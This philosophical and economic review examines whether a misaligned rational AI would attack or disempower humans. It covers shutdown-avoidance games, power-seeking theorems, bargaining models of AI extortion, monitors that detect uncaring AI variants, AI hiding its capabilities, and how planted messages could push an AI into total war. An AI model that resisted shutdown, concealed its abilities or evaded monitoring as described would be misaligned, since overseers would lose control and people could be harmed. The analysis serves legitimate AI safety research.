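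The argument assumes that the AI's incentive to attack stays the same whatever humans do. But all this AI gains from attacking is freedom from the risk of shutdown. If humans who trusted it never shut it down, p would be 0, cooperating would be worth r/(1 − g), and attacking would leave the AI worse off by r + C. Peace would then be an equilibrium even if the AI cared nothing for people. Saklakov's result depends on assuming that "trusting" humans are as likely to shut the AI down as before. For this to work, the AI would have to believe that humans would go on leaving it running. Even then, it might still attack if it wanted human resources. If taking them raised its reward to 1.5r per step, an attack with C = 0 would be worth 148.5r to an AI with g = 0.99, compared with 100r for cooperating with no risk of shutdown.

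Saklakov also assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's incentives, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. This is a demanding assumption given Saklakov's own argument, elsewhere in the preprint, that calculating whether a complex AI would gain from attacking may be computationally intractable. Humans would more likely have to guess whether it would.

Finally, the model represents an aligned AI as one for which C is enormous. Such an AI never attacks, but this restates what "aligned" means here without showing how anyone could build one. A penalty that is large but not enormous may not prevent an attack. With g = 0.999 and p = 0.01, the AI would attack whenever C was below about 908r, so a built-in aversion equal to 900 steps of reward would not stop it. An AI that cared about people would differ in more than C, because its reward at every later step would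 depend on how they were doing.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

According to Saklakov, an AI without such an aversion would resist shutdown for almost any reward function, and earlier theorems about power-seeking prove it. What those theorems establish is more limited. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. They define the power of a state as how well an agent in that state could do, averaged over a range of possible reward functions:

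Power(s) = ((1 − g)/g) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most that the agent can earn from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as g approaches 1. Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that humans have shut down stays in one state for ever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in the better one, has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

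The theorems start with any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. One action "tends to be optimal" compared with another if it is the better choice under at least as many of these assignments as the other is. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and that the four rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 18.

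Turner and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward and has at least one other state to settle in, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffled versions of every reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises this bound to three quarters in a small example environment, and suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately in Pac-Man. The fraction therefore depends on how many alternatives the environment offers. Saklakov treats the exceptions as a vanishingly small set, but neither bound supports that as a general rule. The figures in Saklakov's preprint also count against this view, since they include agents that want to keep running but do better to accept the risk of shutdown than to attack.

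None of these results shows that an agent would attack anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand formally whether power-seeking tends to disempower other agents. An AI that wanted to keep running might hide a copy of itself and leave humans alone.

### Why useful power may not be worth pursuing

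Critics of instrumental convergence mostly accept that power would be useful to many agents, but deny that those agents would therefore try to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and accumulate resources.

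Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would serve many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone forecasting catastrophe has to show that AIs would want power so much that they would accept humanity's permanent disempowerment to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor and may give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners. How far such a modest concern would restrain an AI depends on how much the AI could gain by overriding it, as the penalty of 900 steps illustrates.

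Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically by asking what a perfectly rational AI would do if its desires were a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to please the AI, that the AI is equally likely to like each outcome more than average or less than average, and that knowing how much it likes one outcome reveals nothing about the rest. Under these assumptions, an AI choosing between two acts is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat biased towards those that leave less to chance. In one example, it has a 38 per cent chance of choosing the most predictable of three acts, and 33 and 29 per cent chances of choosing the other two. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping the same desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources as such. For a novel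 and disruptive AI, staying alive might even leave more to chance than ending its life. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

A pessimist could accept all these results and still worry. If an AI with random desires is as likely to prefer attacking humans as leaving them alone, the chance that it attacks is one half when those are its only options. But that number is hard to interpret, because it would change if the AI had more peaceful options or more ways of attacking. It also depends on the AI's desires being random, which Gallow grants only for the sake of argument. He thinks it is fair to suppose that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task.

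Gallow and Turner's group reach different results partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Turner's model, each state has a fixed reward, however the agent reached it. Gallow lets an AI care about the route too, so an AI calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources, even if seizing them would let it calculate more digits in the end. An AI that wanted only to calculate as many digits as possible would not have this preference.

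Other philosophers question the thesis itself. Bostrom and Gallow both expect a rational agent to lean towards preserving its goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require this. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic objection. The thesis needs an account of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, and the paper finds that neither of two leading accounts supports the dangerous conclusions.

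### Possible goals and trained goals

Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that they count possible reward functions, and this count may not be informative about the AIs that people build. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems' reasoning implies that most reward functions favour going there. If so, Dreamland would be an easy way to make AIs harmless. One could reply that a clever AI would see Dreamland as another form of shutdown, but that means giving up the idea that the number of available states predicts what an AI will do.

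He makes the same point about people. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would produce many more criminal versions of him. But it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out a criminal, because the values he got from his upbringing weren't random. AI training isn't random either. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that they may be more likely to choose some shuffled versions than others. But they answer that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

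The theorems also describe optimal policies, whereas real systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to real systems, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has a chapter extending the theory to policies that systems learn in practice. This extension answers the objection about optimality better than the objection about goals. Thorstad says most of the later theorems build on the same model, and he expects many of his objections to apply to them too.

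The remaining dispute is about training. Pessimists point to systems that learned something other than what their designers intended. One agent, which scored points when few tomatoes looked dry, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that such behaviour is far from a willingness to disempower humanity. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. Its answer was no, on the grounds that its aim was to save lives and reduce suffering.

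The simple systems are poor evidence of how far an advanced AI's goals would stray. But the AI in Saklakov's model has no wish to hurt anyone. It attacks because it doesn't care about people and expects to win, so training could produce a dangerous AI just by failing to make it care. GPT-4o's answer shows that it could recognise the moral reasons against mass infection, but an AI could recognise such reasons without caring about them, like the amoralist professor.

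## How long it pays a stronger AI to keep humans well off

An AI that cares nothing for people may still treat them well for as long as it gains by doing so. The third premise of the optimistic argument is that rational sides reach and keep peace wherever both gain from it. The prisoner's dilemma shows that they can fail to reach it. If humans and a much stronger AI do reach peace, how well humans then live depends on what they can withhold from the AI or the harm they can do to it, and this leverage may not last.

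### Why a better worker may leave work to a worse one

The best-known economic reason for the strong to trade with the weak is comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing the task than others would. Someone who is worse than an AI at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, because the AI can't use the same computing power for two jobs at once.

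The economics writer Smith (2024) uses this principle in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* to argue that people could keep well-paid work even if AI surpassed them at every task. In his example, an hour-long appointment is worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human doctor, but the computing power that runs the AI doctor could instead run an AI electrical engineer and produce $2,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200, compared with $1,050 if the AI sees the patient and the human does something else worth, say, $50. It therefore pays to leave the patient to the human, even though the AI is five times better at the job.

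According to Smith, cheaper computing would not change this, because a richer society would also put a higher value on the best uses of AI. But the argument only works if AI is limited by something humans don't use, such as computing power. Humans and AI both need energy, and Smith grants that if people could turn more energy directly into more computing, it might be profitable to starve humans to run more AI. Something similar happened to horses. They were still good at pulling things when motor vehicles arrived, but the land and human effort needed to keep them had become more valuable elsewhere.

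Suppose the land and energy that support the doctor for an hour could instead run AI that does $300 of work. Her $200 appointment would no longer cover the cost of keeping her. The principle of comparative advantage is about how to divide work between two workers who will both be there anyway, so it doesn't show that both are worth keeping. It also doesn't determine how much a worker earns, as *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, so humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

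Smith thinks mass starvation is unlikely, because governments would limit or tax AI's use of energy, and because chip factories are so expensive that energy may never be the main constraint. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal limit on the land and energy data centres use. He also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits. His argument is therefore weakest for an AI that pursues its own goals and is too strong for any government to restrain.

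### When a bandit takes less than everything

Such an AI could take what humans make without paying for it. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare would still take less than everything. In the paper's running example, the AI wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish and weakens humans' position in three stages.

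At the first stage, equally strong AIs control neighbouring areas, and humans can move some of their production to a rival. An AI that takes everything gets a large haul S once and a smaller income s in every later period. If it takes only part of what people produce, so that they stay, it gets T every period. With g again standing for the AI's patience, it does at least as well by holding back if

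g(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back when g is at least 0.5. At g = 0.9, holding back is worth 60 and taking everything 28. Patience protects humans here because an attack reduces the AI's later income, whereas in Saklakov's model an attack made that income safer, so patience made attacking more attractive.

Thompson next considers an AI with no rivals, so humans have nowhere else to go. This case follows the economist Mancur Olson, who compared an autocrat to a "stationary bandit". A bandit passing through takes everything, but one who stays benefits from what his victims produce next year, so he taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. The same formula applies, with s now low because people who have lost everything stop producing much. Thompson adds that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people would produce more. It might also enslave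 them, and would then have reason to keep them healthy and educated if that raised their output.

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no stake in the future. Humans know that it would steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. Their threat to produce nothing extra is credible because they gain nothing from a surplus that the AI steals. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so if it wants more, it has to pay humans in advance to mine it. It will do this if the zinc, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much to it as what it could get by ignoring humans and spending its effort elsewhere.

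| Position of humans | If the AI is patient | If the AI is impatient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival AIs compete for them | It takes part of what they produce | It takes everything once, then they move production to a rival that takes less |
| One AI has a lasting stake in their output | It taxes them | It keeps taking everything |
| The AI has one chance to take | It pays them in advance | It ignores them and they live at subsistence level |

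Thompson says that human welfare gets worse from each case to the next. It does get worse from competing AIs to a single one, since humans who have lost everything can no longer escape, but the payoffs in the last game don't fit this pattern. A patient AI pays humans the full gains from trade, which is their best possible outcome, and even an impatient one leaves them poor but doesn't rob them. Humans do so well partly because the AI in this game can't force them to work, although Thompson accepts elsewhere that it might enslave them.

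All three cases assume that humans make something the AI can't get with fewer resources on its own. Suppose the AI could take the humans' land, mine the zinc itself and earn 7 per period. With S at 10 and T at 6, taking everything would be better at any level of patience. Because Thompson relies on comparative advantage to rule this out, arguing that the AI's computing power would be better used on other things, Smith's exception applies here too. Thompson also suggests that humans could bribe a self-sufficient AI to stop polluting, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find a way to pay, but having more reason to pay doesn't give them anything the AI wants.

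### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Optimists also argue from evolutionary biology. Species with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out. Some cooperate, like the gelada monkeys that let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help them find rodents. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops, but they mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humans, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them. Optimists therefore see no reason to expect a misaligned AI to break this pattern, and think it would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them.

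The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the species that humans leave alone live where there is little that humans want, as plankton do. Rainforest species have done much worse, although the people clearing the forest had nothing against them. And even if greater ability makes every option easier, it doesn't necessarily make them all easier by the same amount. Whether an AI benefits from keeping humans well off depends on whether it wants the land, energy and materials that people live on, and whether it gets enough from people to make up for leaving them these things.

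### How much human help is worth to an AI

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) addresses both questions with one model. Biologists call a relationship a mutualism when each partner does better than it would if the other did not exist. For humans, Mohseni uses life before AI as the comparison.

The model divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and the AI, which gets the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI then makes resources more productive. If s rises to 4, humans need only a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. The value 4 is arbitrary, but it makes the results easy to follow.

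The AI produces k units of whatever it wants from each unit of resources, so k measures its capability. If it loses human help, its output falls by a fraction D, which measures its dependence on humans. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces k(1 − D). If it leaves humans a share x and keeps their help, it produces k(1 − x). An AI that doesn't care about people prefers sharing only if x is less than D. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above 0.25, so a deal can benefit both sides only if D is above 0.25.

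If the AI would lose 40 per cent of its output without humans, giving them any share of the resources between 0.25 and 0.4 leaves both sides better off. If it would lose only 20 per cent, it will give humans at most a fifth of the resources for their help, and their welfare is at most 0.55. The AI may also need to leave humans some minimum share to keep their labour and infrastructure going. If that minimum is above 0.25, D has to exceed the minimum rather than 0.25. Capability makes no difference in itself, because k multiplies both what the AI produces with humans and what it produces alone.

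Comparative advantage can therefore protect people only up to a point. If humans add anything to the AI's output, D is above zero, but to live as well as before they must add more than the share of resources they need. Competition among AIs doesn't remove this limit, because rival AIs can bid up the share they offer for human help, but never above D. When AIs no longer need humans, D falls to zero.

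Mohseni assumes that AI's dependence on humans will fall, rather than deriving this from the model, because AI may come to do all the work humans do and robots may run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for humans keep appearing, the dependence might never end.

Humans have another source of leverage if they can damage the AI when talks fail. Suppose they could destroy 10 units of its output. An AI with a capability of 20 would lose half its output, so it would rather leave humans their quarter even if it no longer needed them. An AI with a capability of 100 would lose only a tenth, so it would refuse to leave them that share. To keep this leverage, humans have to be able to do more damage as the AI grows more capable. Even then, the arrangement isn't a mutualism, because the AI would be better off if humans did not exist.

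### A peaceful bargain that leaves humans worse off

Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. A rational side won't accept less than its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the two sides don't reach an agreement. But for humans, that point can be much worse than life before AI, because if talks fail they may lose a war, or lose land and energy to an AI that outcompetes them for both.

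Mohseni predicts the terms of a deal with a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the division that maximises

(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p

where each side's gain is measured from its disagreement point, and p, between 0 and 1, is the AI's bargaining power. This power covers advantages such as patience and speed. As p approaches 1, the AI keeps nearly all the gains from the deal.

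Suppose a breakdown would halve humans' welfare from its level before AI, to 0.32. Suppose also that the AI produces nothing without humans but loses nothing else from conflict, and that people can keep working on just 5 per cent of the resources. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it offers humans about 9.5 per cent, which gives them a welfare of about 0.32, so they gain almost nothing by accepting. The deal avoids conflict and is efficient, because any change that helped humans would leave the AI worse off. Yet humans are only half as well off as before AI, even though the AI can't produce anything without them.

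Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point more starkly in a comment on Barnett (2024), *Consider granting AIs freedom*. Economists often say that rational sides can find a settlement that both prefer to war. Byrnes answers that an AI could extort such a settlement, for example by demanding money not to release a pandemic, and later demand more. As AIs grew stronger and humans had less to offer, the terms would get worse, until AIs offered people a painless death if they didn't resist, which both sides might still prefer to war.

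Barnett replies that extortion would probably not leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would add so much wealth to the economy. He expects humans could still get something like a comfortable retirement, though he admits he hasn't fully defended this. Mohseni's model also includes the new wealth. In the example above, AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, but humans still lose because their share falls to less than a tenth.

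### How much a fully independent AI would have to care

Once the AI needs nothing from humans and conflict costs it nothing, every resource it leaves them reduces its own output. It will keep them as well off as before only if it cares about their welfare. Mohseni represents this by a weight a, between 0 and 1, and assumes that the AI maximises

(1 − a) × its goal output + a × human welfare

Leaving humans a quarter of the resources costs the AI 0.25k units of output and gives them a welfare of 0.63. The AI prefers this to taking everything only if 0.63a is greater than 0.25k(1 − a), which means that

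a > 0.25k / (0.25k + 0.63)

This is the minimum weight under any form of bargaining. An AI with all the bargaining power needs a higher weight, because it chooses the share itself and stops giving once it values a little more land or energy above the welfare humans would gain from it. The figures below are for s = 4.

| AI's capability (k) | Minimum weight on human welfare | Weight required with full bargaining power |
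| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The figures are illustrations, and they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. If we counted paperclips in boxes of ten, an AI with a capability of 100 would have a capability of 10, and its minimum weight would be 0.80 instead of 0.98, though its behaviour would be the same. So a minimum weight of 0.98 doesn't mean that an AI must be 98 per cent aligned. But if the AI's goals are insatiable, the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever fixed units we use.

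An AI's goals are insatiable in this sense if, as its capability grows, extra resources become worth more and more to it, without limit, relative to what they are worth to humans. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might qualify. One that wants a thousand paperclips and little else would not, and a moderate concern for people might be enough to protect them from it. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of inputs. Where the AI was highly independent and strong in bargaining, and humans had much to lose from a breakdown, the median required weight was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it did not.

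It isn't obvious which kind of goal a trained AI would have. Even an AI with a modest goal, like Bostrom's AI that guards one small region of space, can want a lot of resources if it also wants to be ever more certain of achieving that goal.

### Which AIs spread and which humans keep their leverage

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an AI that cares about people has to survive alongside versions that don't. Mohseni assumes each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. If a caring version leaves humans a quarter of its resources and an uncaring version leaves them nothing, the uncaring one grows faster unless sanctions hold it back. In the model, these include developers retiring a system or customers leaving it. Uncaring versions spread whenever the chance of detecting them, multiplied by the fraction of their resources they then lose, is less than the share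 caring versions give away.

If monitors detect 60 per cent of uncaring versions and take half their resources, the expected loss is 30 per cent. That is above the 25 per cent threshold, so the uncaring versions die out. If monitors detect only 40 per cent, the expected loss is 20 per cent and the uncaring versions take over. When the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the outcome also depends on how many versions are uncaring, because each monitor that stops caring makes detection less likely. With an initial detection rate of 60 per cent, uncaring versions take over if they make up more than about 17 per cent of the population, and otherwise die out.

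An AI's abilities may also get harder to detect. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has reason to hide its ability whether or not it cares about them, as long as hiding takes little effort and usually works. One caring AI is also not enough. AIs that care about people benefit when any of them helps people, so each would rather let another give the help, and those that give most grow most slowly. Mohseni says this counts against a suggestion by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that a single well-aligned AI might suffice.

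The result depends heavily on the assumption that resources determine which AIs spread. If developers instead copy the systems that treat people best, the process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection. Mohseni counts this as a sanction, so the model allows for it, but it works only as long as humans choose which systems to copy and can tell which ones care about people.

Even if an AI depends completely on an input that humans supply, some humans may have no leverage over it. If several identical groups can supply the input, they will undercut one another until each gets only what it would have got without a deal. Only those who control something the AI can't get elsewhere keep their leverage, such as a coalition that controls the supply of computer chips.

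In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent, even if the AI doesn't care about its welfare. The rest of the population stays better off than before only if the AI puts a weight of 0.81 on their welfare when it is just half independent. The groups differ because the example assumes that the rest have less bargaining power and would lose more if talks failed. If they had the same bargaining power and losses as the small group, they too would need no care from a half-independent AI. Still, the example shows how humans could keep leverage over an AI while most people became worse off.

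### Whether an AI would bother to harm people it does not need

Barnett argues that losing influence would also make people safer. As human labour mattered less, AIs would find it easier to harm humans but would have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers almost never interfere with anyone's plans today, so nobody needs to fight them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might want to fight them.

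Barnett considers the objection that humans might be more like wild animals, which people kill by clearing land without meaning them any harm. He replies that humans, unlike wild animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. He adds that AIs might want a norm that protects the less capable, because newer AIs will one day outclass them too. This last point is doubtful. An AI gains from such a norm only if its successors follow it, and sparing humans today would not make them do so unless they had reasons of their own. AIs could also adopt a norm that protects older AIs but not humans.

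Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing when their mutualism with an AI breaks down if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have. The AI would leave them alone, but it would have no reason to make them better off. They would end up worse off than before only if they had something the AI wanted. Even then, the AI could leave them with less without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Barnett's argument is strongest against the fear that AIs would eliminate humans as rivals, and weaker against the fear that they would use up what humans live on.

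Optimists often add that a rich AI could keep humans alive with almost none of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky replies to one version of this argument by saying that the sacrifice being small doesn't give the AI a reason to make it. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would reduce its income by about one part in two billion. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

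That is correct for an AI that doesn't care about people at all and has nothing to fear from them. But in Mohseni's model, the smaller the share humans need, the less care or leverage it takes to secure that share. If capability rose from 1 to 100 and resources in human hands became a hundred times as productive, the minimum weight would stay at 0.28 instead of rising to 0.98. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human needs would shrink so fast, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is. An AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever it gets.

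People may also want more than comfort. Mohseni extends the model to humans who value being able to correct the AI, and finds that the AI then has to care about them to some degree, even if its own goal can be fully satisfied, because correction threatens that goal. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept it. Barnett might be satisfied with a comfortable retirement for humans, but they would still be disempowered if they had no say in their future.

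### Mitochondria, horses and the law

Very unequal partnerships can last in nature. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, descend from free-living bacteria and have stayed with their hosts ever since. Mohseni replies that the weaker partner in such cases survives for one of two reasons. The first is that the stronger partner still needs it, and the weaker partner can disappear when that need ends. One single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do an essential job, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The second is that the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. Humans might survive in that position, but the AI would control how they lived.

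Others would rely on institutions. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that under such a law people could live on income from what they own. Barnett, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein would let AIs own property and make contracts, so that the AIs have more to gain from trade than from theft. In Barnett's example, a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities would make more paperclips by buying and manufacturing them legally than by stealing and risking deactivation.

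Byrnes objects that an AI allowed to own property might make still more paperclips if it could also start a pandemic without being caught. He thinks human institutions work largely because nearly everyone, including most police officers and judges, wants to follow their society's norms. If nobody had that motive, the enforcers would break the rules too whenever they would benefit. Barnett replies that property and contract law developed because they were useful, and that AIs facing similar problems would have reason to adopt similar rules. This seems plausible for dealings among AIs of comparable strength, but it is less clear why those rules would have to protect humans who no longer had anything to trade.

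In Mohseni's model, the law can protect a weak party by ensuring that the strong one loses by breaking an agreement. But that loss has to stay large compared with what the AI can produce. If the AI is only a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and everyone else's welfare depends on how much those people care about them. If a law still binds the AI after humans have lost their leverage, something else must be enforcing it. This could be another AI, in which case that AI's concern for humans matters, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

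Such a constraint would be easier to secure early. An AI that expects to grow stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it could later demand better ones. Humans who foresee worse terms may halt its development, even though both sides would lose. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AIs to future terms while humans can still stop the transition to more independent systems, because a later agreement would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

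## How a rational agent can do harm on incomplete or misleading data

Saklakov's AI knows how likely humans are to shut it down, and Mohseni's knows how much output it would lose without humans. The fourth premise of the optimistic argument is that a real AI would also judge such facts correctly. But a real AI would have to estimate these facts from evidence that may be incomplete, biased, or planted to deceive it.

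A rational agent acts on its beliefs, which can be false even if it has drawn them carefully from everything it has seen. It can therefore choose rationally and still do something terrible by our standards, and perhaps by its own. An AI that cared about people could make this mistake as easily as one that didn't, so good goals alone would not make a rational AI safe.

### Best on the evidence and best in fact

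*Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* (Fox, 2019) describes a doctor, Jill, whose patient will soon die without treatment. She has two pills and no time for more research. Recent journal articles and the colleagues she respects all indicate that pill A is the cure and pill B is lethal, but in fact A is lethal and B is the cure. If Jill prescribes A, she will have reasoned well, but her patient will die.

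Pill A is best given what Jill has reason to believe (the evidence-relative sense), while pill B is best given how things are (the fact-relative sense). Philosophers disagree about which sense determines what she ought to do. Objectivists say she ought to prescribe B, because only B will save the patient. Perspectivists say she ought to prescribe A, because anything else would be irresponsible. Fox objects that if the objectivists were right, no theory of what people ought to do could ever correctly guide anyone's action.

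Jill doesn't know that the two senses conflict, but sometimes an agent does. In a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three pills. Pill B will greatly improve the patient's condition but not fully cure it. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and the other is lethal, and the doctor can't tell which is which. Suppose a full cure is worth 100, the improvement 90 and death 0. Guessing between the other two pills has an expected value of 50, so the sensible choice is B, even though the doctor knows that one of the others would be better.

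*Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) discusses a similar case from Parfit, who credits Donald Regan. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft.

| Action | If the miners are in shaft A | If the miners are in shaft B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten drown |
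| Block shaft B | All ten drown | All ten live |
| Block neither | Nine live | Nine live |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one shaft saves five people on average, while blocking neither saves nine for certain. Almost everyone agrees that the rescuers should block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save more people.

Now suppose the rescuers find tools near shaft A, and this raises the probability that the miners are there to 0.95. Blocking A would save 9.5 people on average, so it becomes the rational choice. But if the miners are actually in shaft B, all ten drown, whereas the rescuers would have saved nine if they had never found the tools.

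High confidence isn't always enough to justify acting. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road. Very probably no car is coming, and if so, it would be best to speed through. The driver still ought to slow down, because a collision would be so much worse than a short delay. If the hazard were only a puddle, it might be fine to speed. Similarly, an AI that was 95 per cent sure an attack would turn out well could have good reason to hold back if failure would be bad enough. But the AI's own goals determine what counts as bad, so an AI indifferent to people would not count their deaths.

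Fox thinks it doesn't help Jill to say that she ought to prescribe A in one sense and B in another, because she still has to decide which pill to give. Kolodny and MacFarlane object that distinguishing two senses of "ought" makes advice hard to explain. If someone who knows where the miners are tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A," he is disagreeing with them, but the two-sense view implies that he is only changing the subject.

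We can test the optimist's premise without settling this dispute. To predict what a rational AI will do, we need to know what its beliefs recommend, and to predict how its actions will affect people, we also need to know whether those beliefs are true. The premise matters because it links these two predictions. An adviser also matters because someone who knows what the AI doesn't might be able to correct it before it acts.

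### How a false report can start a war

Bad data is especially dangerous when each side is deciding whether to trust the other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes a game in which humans and AIs are already in conflict. Each side chooses between limited war, fought for a better settlement, and total war, fought to incapacitate the other side completely.

| | Column limits the war | Column wages total war |
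| --- | --- | --- |
| Row limits the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| Row wages total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Economists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither side gains by exploiting the other's restraint. A side that wages total war against an opponent who holds back gets 0.3, but it gets 0.4 if it holds back too. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual total war, because a side that holds back alone gets nothing.

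What a side should do depends on what it expects. If t is the probability that the other side will wage total war, then

Value of total war = 0.1t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.3 − 0.2t

Value of limited war = 0.4(1 − t) = 0.4 − 0.4t

Even an agent with no wish to destroy its opponent will try to do so once it thinks the opponent is more likely than not to try the same, because total war is the better choice when that probability, t, is above 0.5.

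Suppose an AI starts with t = 0.2. Limiting the war is worth 0.32 to it and total war is worth 0.26, so it holds back. Then it intercepts a message suggesting that humans are planning an all-out attack. Suppose such a message would turn up half the time if humans were planning one, and a tenth of the time if they weren't, because of rumours and misreadings. In 100 such situations, humans would be planning an attack in 20, and 10 of those would produce a message. The other 80 would produce 8. So 10 out of 18 messages would be true warnings, and the AI should raise t to about 0.56. Total war is now worth slightly more than restraint, 0.19 against 0.18, so the AI attacks. The numbers are illustrative, but this is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence.

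Now suppose someone selects what the AI sees and passes on only hostile messages, inventing them if necessary. If the AI knows this, the message is no evidence of what humans are planning, because it would have received a hostile message either way. It leaves t at 0.2 and holds back. The AI receives the same message in both cases, and the only difference is whether it knows how the message reached it.

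An AI could partly protect itself by being suspicious. If it thought there was a 5 per cent chance that someone was selecting its messages in this way, a single hostile message would raise t to only about 0.48, and it would hold back. But someone who wanted to start the war could do so by sending a second hostile message, which would raise t to about 0.55 because two such messages are also much more likely if humans are hostile.

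The AI in this example follows the evidence it has and doesn't miscalculate. If humans were in fact going to hold back, its choice leaves it worse off too, with a payoff of 0.3 instead of 0.4. Its mistaken belief that humans will attack can also become true, because humans who find out what the AI has been reading have reason to expect an attack, and in this game that gives them reason to attack first.

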